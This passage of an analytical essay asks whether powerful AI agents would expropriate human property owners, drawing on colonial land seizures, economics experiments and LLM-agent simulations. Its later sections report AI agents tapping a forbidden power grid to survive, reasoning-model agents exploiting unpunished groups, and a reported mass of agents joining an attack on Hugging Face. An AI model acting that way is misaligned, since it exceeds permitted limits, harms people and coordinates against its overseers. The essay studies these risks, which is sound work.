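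Another rule stopped settlers from competing as buyers. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court held that only the government could acquire Indian land, by purchase or by just war. Kades argues that the lack of competition kept prices low. If AI agents adopted a similar rule, having many of them would do little for human owners, because a human who wanted to sell land or buy protection would in effect have only one party to deal with.

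### Raid or trade?

The United States bought much more Indian land than it took in battle. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why Americans sometimes negotiated and sometimes fought. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, they answered that the choice depends on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Both sides can gain from a deal because fighting is expensive, and the price of the land depends on what each side expects from a fight.

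Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to the tribe that owns it. The settlers have a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight, which would cost each side 15. They can expect 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 from fighting, so they would pay up to 45 for the land. The tribe can expect 0.3 × 60 − 15 = 3 from fighting, so any price between 3 and 45 leaves both sides better off than fighting would.

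If negotiating also costs the settlers 30, they can still offer the tribe up to 15. But if taxpayers provide an army, fighting costs the settlers nothing, and they can expect to gain 70 from it. They would then spend no more than 30 in total to buy the land, and negotiation alone would use all of it, so they fight. Buying the land for 3 would leave the settlers and taxpayers with a combined 67, compared with 55 from a fight, but the settlers make the choice and don't pay for the war.

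Anderson and McChesney use counts of treaties and battles in each decade. In a summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the journalist John Tierney says that treaties far outnumbered battles from 1790 to 1840. He says that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and that after the Civil War battles soared while treaties ceased. The International Center for Law & Economics, in its summary of *Raid or Trade?*, dates the end of the more peaceful period to about 1830.

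One explanation for the change is that negotiation became harder as settlers moved west. Many eastern tribes farmed land whose boundaries their neighbours recognised, while Plains tribes followed bison herds and found it harder to enforce claims to particular areas. But Anderson and McChesney particularly emphasise the replacement of local militias by a standing army. Militiamen had to leave their farms and risk their own lives. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an essay from a libertarian think tank, quotes their argument that professional soldiers can gain from war even when the population as a whole loses. Settlers and railway companies could also pass the cost of taking land on to the public.

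The timing fits this explanation only partly. Tierney dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, about when battles overtook treaties. The American Conservative and the Independent Institute date it to the end of the Civil War in 1865. If the later date is right, the army may have made the fighting worse but can't have started the shift from treaties to battles. The end of treaties is also weaker evidence than it looks. Congress voted in 1871 to stop making them partly because the House resented the Senate's control over treaties, and the government kept making agreements with tribes under another name.

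A treaty wasn't always a free exchange either. Kades thinks Anderson and McChesney draw too sharp a line between raiding and trading, because the government used many methods in between. Settlers spread disease and thinned the game that tribes hunted, which weakened resistance without a battle. Wood (1992) studied treaty terms in *The elasticity of force* and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for land.

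Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) add coercion to the model in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*. The settlers first choose a level of violence, and the Indigenous people choose how much to resist. The settlers then make an offer, and if the Indigenous people reject it, the two sides fight for the land. The settlers use violence to reduce what they pay, and they use more of it when resistance is costlier. In the example above, if settlers raised the tribe's cost of fighting from 15 to 18, the tribe would expect to gain nothing from a fight and might sell for almost nothing.

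Human owners could be in an even weaker position. If they valued their land at 100, had a 5 per cent chance of keeping it in a fight, and would lose 5 by fighting, they too would expect to gain nothing by fighting. An AI agent could then get them to sign a contract for a token price. A common police force would make matters worse if agents that wanted human land could direct it while all the others helped to pay for it, because free-riding would then no longer protect the owners.

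### The Cherokees and the precedent that alarmed few settlers

The taking of Indian land is a closer parallel than slavery, because the United States had recognised Indian nations as owners. Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022), show that the government first treated these nations as sovereign, but the courts, Congress, presidents and the army then changed the rules to give settlers more land. Settlers' property rights strengthened as those of Indigenous nations weakened. Even low levels of settlement nearby sped up the transfer of land.

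This is a serious problem for the argument from fear of precedent. Most American farmers evidently didn't conclude that they would be the next to lose their property, and they kept buying and improving land. In 1840, two years after soldiers began forcing the Cherokees from their homes, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that no people loved property more keenly than the Americans.

Assadi considers the removal of the Cherokees a mistake, blames it partly on racist ideology, and sees it as a break with Thomas Jefferson's policy. Historians describe more continuity between Jefferson and Andrew Jackson. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia to buy out Indian land claims within the state once it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. The next year Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Indians fall into debt, because they would then sell land to pay it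 off.

The people who pushed for removal also had material reasons. The Cherokees held good cotton land, and prospectors found gold there in the late 1820s. Georgia gave the land to its citizens by lottery. The Cherokees had a written constitution and won a case in the Supreme Court in 1832, but neither the state nor the president enforced the ruling. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty that sold the land for $5 million, though most Cherokees opposed it. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 Cherokees died as a result of the removal.

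Assadi may still be right that removal was bad for the United States as a whole. The Seminoles of Florida resisted it in a seven-year war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers. The loss of trust among tribes further west could explain the rise in battles after about 1840, but so could the growth of the army and the move onto the Plains. But most of this harm fell on people other than the Georgians who won land in the lottery. AI agents could make the same collective mistake even if each reasoned well, as long as those that gained from a seizure could leave the damage to others.

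### India's princes

Assadi's second example is more encouraging. He told AXRP that the royal house of Hyderabad lost its lands only in 1948, after British rule in India had ended. At independence in 1947, more than 500 princely states covered about two-fifths of the combined territory of those states and British India.

The princes' security depended heavily on their usefulness. In the 1790s the ruler of Hyderabad, the Nizam, was a valuable ally to the East India Company against Mysore and the Marathas, the other main powers in southern and central India. In 1798 he dismissed his French-trained troops and accepted a Company force, and two years later he ceded territory to pay for it. By 1818 the Company had defeated both rivals, and the Nizam had no other ally to choose. He kept his throne, but in 1853 the British took over the administration of Berar, one of his richest provinces, to pay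 for their troops.

Other princes did worse. From 1848 to 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. He also took Awadh, arguing that its king governed badly. After the rebellion of 1857 the British government promised to stop annexing territory. Many princes had stayed loyal during the rebellion, and British officials now saw them as a source of stability.

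After independence, the princes were more like idle owners. Most gave up their powers in return for annual payments, which India's constitution guaranteed. The payments were a tiny part of the national budget, but many voters resented them. When the president tried to end them by withdrawing recognition from the princes in 1970, the Supreme Court ruled against him. Parliament then abolished the payments by amending the constitution in 1971. The princes kept much of their private wealth, so this was a partial seizure. Other owners had some reason to worry, because the government had nationalised the largest banks in 1969, but that didn't save the princes. Their payments had lasted for about twenty years after their political usefulness ended.

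### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that served the strong side's interests. But his claim that the British had no authorities to negotiate with is doubtful.

Aboriginal Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists in the war of the 1820s and early 1830s. In 1830 the governor sent over 2,000 men across the island to capture them, mostly without success. He then relied on George Augustus Robinson, who travelled among the survivors and persuaded them to stop fighting. The historian Henry Reynolds argued in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that they had accepted a negotiated settlement. In 1846 a group of them petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement and that the government had broken its promises.

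The government had moved about 200 people to Flinders Island, where most of them died, and only 47 remained when it closed the settlement in 1847. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from women who lived with sealers on nearby islands. If Reynolds is right, a lack of common institutions wasn't the main obstacle to a deal. The British could make promises, but nobody could make them keep those promises once the fighting had stopped.

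Rivalry with France also helped bring the British to Tasmania. A French expedition had been exploring the area, and the governor of New South Wales founded a settlement there in 1803 partly to keep the French out. The French never returned to contest it, so the rivalry brought the British sooner without giving the islanders a second power to bargain with.

### What weak peoples had that idle owners would lack

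In nearly all of these cases, the weak side could still do something that the strong side valued. Polish peasants paid taxes, Africans grew crops for export, and the Haudenosaunee supplied furs and warriors. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, settlers are more likely to buy land than to fight for it if the Indigenous people depend on the settlers' economy, because the payment is then worth more to the Indigenous people. Humans living off their property would probably depend heavily on AI agents for goods. That could make them willing to sell cheaply, but it wouldn't give the agents a reason to protect them.

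Weak peoples also had some force, even when they lost. The Seminoles and the Tasmanians made seizure difficult for years, and Menelik's army defeated a European power. Human owners who couldn't defend their property at all would be weaker than any of these groups. But disease killed large numbers of American Indians and made their land much easier to take. AI agents wouldn't automatically have a similar advantage, although they might be able to create one.

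The strong and the weak were also the same species. They could learn each other's languages, marry and have children. John Ross, who led the Cherokees' resistance to removal, was mostly of Scottish descent. This didn't prevent any of these seizures, but it gave the victims advocates among the strong. Missionaries and church groups campaigned against the Indian Removal Act of 1830, and the House of Representatives passed it by only 102 votes to 97, so three members could have defeated it by changing sides. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo find that activists who make resistance easier can reduce violence and raise the price that the weak side receives. They give the example of American veterans who joined the Standing Rock Sioux in protests against an oil pipeline. AI agents that cared about people, if any existed, could give human owners the same kind of help.

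## What do experiments with people and AI agents show about taking from the weak?

In an experiment, researchers can change one feature of a small society and keep the rest the same. They can't do that with history, so they can't find out what would have happened to Poland with one strong neighbour instead of three. Economists have run many experiments in which people can work, guard what they have or take from others, with no police or courts to stop them. More recently, AI researchers have built similar societies out of language models.

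No experiment seems to have tested the case most relevant here, in which an owner who can neither work nor fight lives among several strong agents. In nearly all existing designs, the weak side can produce something, fight back or leave. The results are therefore better evidence of how the strong treat weak workers than of how they would treat owners who cannot work.

### Four elites and eight peasants

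Rogers, Smith and Wilson, in *Violence, access, and competition in the market for protection*, ran the experiment closest to that case, with ten sessions of twelve students each. In each session, the four who did best in a tournament became "elites" and the other eight "peasants", though the students saw the labels "castles" and "people". A peasant could earn nothing alone. If an elite invested 2 cents in a peasant in its territory, the peasant produced 10 cents, and they could repeat this every five seconds for 33 minutes.

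An elite could capture a peasant and take at most 4 of the 10 cents by force, which left the peasant with 0.9 and destroyed the other 5.1. An elite could also free the peasant, who then decided how much to hand over and could move to another elite. For 24 cents, an elite could fire a cannonball that drove away a rival's peasants. A shield gave each of those peasants a 50% chance of staying.

Both versions of the experiment had four elites and eight peasants. In one, each elite had room for three peasants, so there were twelve places. In the other, each elite had room for only one, so at least four peasants were always without work.

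| | Room for three peasants | Room for one peasant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of output a free peasant kept (second half) | 63% | 28% |
| Share of peasants' time spent working as captives | 32% | 9% |
| Average income per peasant every five seconds | 5.0 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Cannonballs fired per session | 27 | 2 |
| Share of possible earnings achieved | 72% | 91% |

The income row combines the session averages and includes time when a peasant produced nothing. Peasants earned about three times as much when the elites had places to fill, even though the elites fought more and held more captives. The elites never agreed on a common price, and the chat logs contain no discussion of one.

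The chats show how rivalry helped. One captive complained about his pay and secretly asked another elite to free him. That elite fired a cannonball, but the captor's shield held. The captive then told his captor he wouldn't ask others to rescue him if the pay was good, and he got a raise. But in the version with too few places, a peasant handing over 7 of every 10 cents asked to hand over only 6. A few minutes later the elite threw him out and took in another peasant, who sent 7.

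AI agents with no use for human labour would resemble elites with no places to fill. Adding more such elites wouldn't help the peasants, because it was demand for their work that raised their pay. But peasants without work only missed a chance to earn. No elite could take money a peasant had already earned, so the experiment doesn't show whether savings would have been safe. It also doesn't compare several elites with one.

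When the elites competed, their revenue in the second half averaged about 3.4 cents per peasant, slightly less than the 4 cents they could have made from the most profitable use of force. An elite had no reason to insist on much more than 4 cents, since its rivals would offer better terms, and little reason to accept much less, since it could use force instead. Force brought in only 4 cents because Rogers and colleagues set rules under which it destroyed value. The result is discouraging for idle owners, because if an AI agent could change an entry in a share register without destroying any value, it could get all 10 cents by force, and competition would give it no reason to settle for less.

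### When the poorer side catches up

Poor contestants sometimes gain on rich ones in an open conflict. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. He argued that the poorer side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

Suppose two sides own 70 and 30 units. Each divides its units between work and fighting. Everything they produce goes into one pot, and each side's share of the pot equals its share of all the fighting units. If each side chooses its best response to the other, each puts 25 units into fighting, the remaining 50 go into work, and each side ends up with 25. The side that began with 30 loses 5, and the side that began with 70 loses 45.

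Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the idea in 24 experiments with 279 people. Most participants pursued their own interest, much as the model predicts, although they became more cooperative when they kept the same partner for many rounds. The results supported the paradox of power. The three economists note in *The Paradox of Power* (2008) that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in force brings a much larger share of the winnings.

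In the example, a very poor side would do surprisingly well. If humans had 2 units and an AI agent had 98, the humans would put both units into fighting, the agent would put in about 12, and the humans would end up with about 12. But this assumes that a unit of human fighting is as effective as a unit of the agent's. If it were only a hundredth as effective, the humans would still end up with about 1.4, because the agent would gain more by working than by fighting harder. If the humans couldn't fight at all, they would get nothing. Even a little coercive power could therefore be worth much more to human owners than none.

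Unequal strength can also make a peaceful settlement harder. In Herbst, Konrad and Morath's *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (2015), players bargained knowing that they would fight if they failed to agree. Fights were more likely between more unequal players when the players chose their own demands, but inequality made no difference when the experimenters proposed a division. Existing property titles might serve as the proposed division between AI agents and humans. But an agent that could take everything with almost no loss to itself would have little reason to accept it.

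### Can weak owners protect one another?

Weak owners might also join forces. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, tested this in twelve sessions of six students each. Each student started with between 19 and 29 units, depending on their quiz results. A unit kept as savings earned money every second, but other students could steal it. Students could also turn units into attack or defence, which earned nothing. If a raider had 10 units of attack and the target had 5 units of defence, the raid had a 10 in 15 chance of success. A successful raid normally took one unit, and the raider then had to wait 20 seconds.

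In half of the sessions, students could form groups that pooled their defence and could lend one another units of attack. Students didn't save more in these sessions. They kept an average of 27.7 per cent of their units in savings, compared with 35.1 per cent in the other sessions, a difference that may be due to chance. The rest went into attack or defence. In two sessions of each kind, everyone eventually stopped fighting and put everything into savings.

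Groups in the sessions did not generally merge into a single dominant one, although the philosopher Robert Nozick had argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that protective groups in one area would tend to. In one session, all six students joined the same group, but they went on robbing one another as often as before, and the group later broke up. In another, five students joined together, and the sixth couldn't get through their combined defences. An alliance that robs outsiders while keeping the peace among its members is therefore possible, but it doesn't always form, even in a small group.

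One uncooperative player could be enough to prevent peace. In a session without groups, several students agreed to stop stealing, but one stayed mostly silent and never committed, and the agreement failed. In the most peaceful session, students kept 88.2 per cent of their units in savings. They agreed early to stop raiding, then spent much of the remaining time returning what they had stolen. In one of the more violent sessions, a student gave units to two others who had lost almost everything. The students who returned or gave away units gained nothing by doing so, and selfish AI agents might not do the same.

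Under the rules, a raid on someone with no defence always succeeded, so a single raider could have taken 24 undefended units in about eight minutes, and five raiders could have done it in less than two. Every student could buy some defence, however, so nobody was as helpless as a human owner might be. The students started with slightly different amounts, but Smith and colleagues didn't vary the inequality or the number of players.

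### What makes people stop stealing?

Talking reduces theft only sometimes. Smith and colleagues based their design on a 2008 experiment by Powell and Wilson on "Hobbesian jungles", named after Thomas Hobbes, who thought life without government would be violent. Powell and Wilson's participants couldn't chat or give units away. Smith and colleagues allowed both in their six sessions without groups, but those sessions were no more efficient on average than Powell and Wilson's eight.

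In *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2016), by contrast, most participants put far less effort into theft when they could write freely to one another, and most groups became much more efficient. Group members could also protect everyone's wealth together with little effort, which may have made an agreement easier to keep. AI agents might gain from communication in the same way, but an agreement among them would help human owners only if it covered human property.

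Private defences can even make matters worse. In the experiment reported in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010), people could specialise and trade, but they could also freely steal from one another. Respect for property still emerged in some groups, where members saw that they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would be better off without theft, and showed by their actions that they meant to keep their word. When participants could also pay for private protection, results tended to be worse.

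In five of six sessions of a related experiment, some participants turned theft into trade. Each let the other take some goods in return for taking some too, and this exchange eventually displaced theft. *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* calls this "mutual taking". Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) saw a similar change in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*. Many people first tried to take resources from others but later gave to one another voluntarily. Their supplies ran high and low at different times, so a person with plenty at one time might need help later.

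In these experiments, restraint benefited the would-be thief because the victim would have something to give later, and stealing could put that at risk. This incentive wouldn't protect an idle landowner, because whoever takes her field also gets its later crops.

### Language models that can rob

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a society of language-model agents that could rob one another. Each of the nine agents started with 2 units of food and 10 of land. Every day they could farm, trade or rob, and stronger agents were more likely to win fights. At first they robbed one another freely. Later they accepted one agent as an absolute ruler in return for security, and peaceful trade replaced robbery.

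In this simulation, rivalry ended with a single ruler, and weak agents accepted that ruler because it protected them. But all nine agents could farm, so the ruler had productive subjects. Dai and colleagues drew the agents' strengths at random but kept the differences small so that no agent would dominate too soon. This largely excluded the extreme inequality that human owners might face. They also varied the population size, the agents' memories and the wording of the prompts, and found that how the society developed depended on such settings.

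*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes something closer to a race for unguarded assets. It tested whether models would harm humans to survive. Four agents shared a battery and could also tap a forbidden power grid. In one run, the battery ran out and all four agents moved to the grid in the same turn. They began tapping it the next turn and continued until the end. One agent wrote that this was "ethically questionable" but that survival came first. A turn later, it mentioned that a rival had already tapped the grid.

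The agents in that run didn't have to face an owner or fear punishment, and they were running out of power. AI agents that owned most of the world's wealth could survive without taking human property, so they would have a much weaker reason to take it. The run also doesn't show whether a lone agent would have spared the grid. All four had the same need for power, and each might have tapped the grid even without rivals.

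*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed AI agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents move around a grid gathering resources. Every model tested tried to survive, although the instructions didn't tell it to. Some models put their own survival above everything else, some gave up resources to help the group, and some concentrated on reproducing. AI agents could therefore all try to survive and still treat weak owners very differently.

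### Does better reasoning lead to more restraint?

GovSim, a 2024 simulation, tests whether language-model agents can share a resource without exhausting it. The agents manage a fishery, a pasture or a pollution problem. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of unequal power among language-model agents, notes that only a small fraction of the models in GovSim sustained the resource. Most failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of taking too much. GovSim gave every agent the same role and the same right to take, so it didn't test how strong agents treat weak ones.

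Fear of precedent requires similar foresight, and an agent that doesn't foresee an empty lake probably won't foresee that seizing human property might make its own less safe. More capable agents might do better. According to *PAVE* (2026), which reviews several of these simulations, weaker models exhausted the shared resource within a few rounds when nobody enforced limits, while only the most capable models kept cooperating by reasoning alone.

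But better reasoning doesn't always produce restraint. *PAVE* also describes an experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. Agents built on GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while agents built on reasoning models consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it. The two results can both hold, because a capable agent may take less from a lake when it will need fish later, and take more from other agents when it expects to get away with it. It would also expect to get away with taking from human owners who couldn't retaliate.

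In another simulation that *PAVE* reviews, groups of GPT-4 agents that elected a leader were better off and lasted longer than groups without one. But those agents could vote, whereas human owners might have no vote in an AI society. *PAVE* also points out that none of the studies it reviews removed enforcement partway through to see whether the agents would return to following the rules. This gap matters because AI agents might respect human property only while courts protected it.

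### What prompts, roles and copies do to the evidence

Researchers often tell simulated agents what to care about. Dai and colleagues told theirs to seek survival, pleasure, peace and social status out of self-interest, and gave each one a level of aggressiveness and greed. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), each agent has an assigned moral type that the others can see. Knowing whom to trust from the start could make cooperation much easier than among agents that can hide their intentions. Agents in that simulation also lose one health point just for trying to rob another.

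How well a group of AI agents does depends on their instructions, but also on how scarce resources are and which model the agents use. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports simulations with agents instructed to be altruistic or selfish, running each combination ten times for up to 50 rounds. Altruistic groups did best when resources were scarce, but groups with equal numbers of altruistic and selfish agents did best when resources were plentiful. Under scarcity, populations of DeepSeek-R1 agents survived almost to the 50-round limit, while those built on the other models tended to collapse earlier whatever the starting mix.

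A robbery in one of these simulations may therefore show only that the model can play a robber. But real AI agents will have instructions too. If a company told an agent to maximise profit and the agent concluded that it should seize land, the owner would lose the land even if the agent was only playing a role. The simulations are more useful for finding out which instructions lead to theft than for estimating how often agents would steal without such instructions.

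The agents may also be repeating stories from their training text, which includes Hobbes, histories of conquest and many tales about bandits and kings. A simulated society that moves from robbery to an absolute ruler could be following a familiar plot rather than discovering that a ruler is useful. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* suggests that models learn to value survival from human writing. Researchers could test for imitation by replacing robbery and land with unfamiliar terms while keeping the same losses and gains. If the agents still robbed the weak, imitation would be a less likely explanation.

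Agents that imitate people well in one setting can also fail to do so in another. *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* used simple software agents, not language models, set to behave like people when property was secure. When theft was possible, the agents behaved differently from people because they didn't come up with taking from each other as a way to trade. Once the researchers gave them that option, they adopted it and matched human behaviour again. An experiment on AI agents might likewise miss a form of cooperation, or a way to rob people, because its rules don't include it.

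Many copies of one model also provide less evidence about competition than you might expect from their number. If one copy has habits that lead it to rob humans, the others probably share them, so none would defend the victims. Increasing the copies from two to ten would therefore barely test whether more rivals make human owners safer. In volunteer's dilemma experiments with copied models, too, a shared habit can look like a response to the other players.

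Copies may also find it easier to act together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, so we cannot count on separate instances failing to coordinate. But the agents were taking part in the same evaluation and may have had much the same goal, which would make them more like one agent than hundreds of rivals. Their cooperation is therefore weaker evidence that agents competing for property would join forces against humans.
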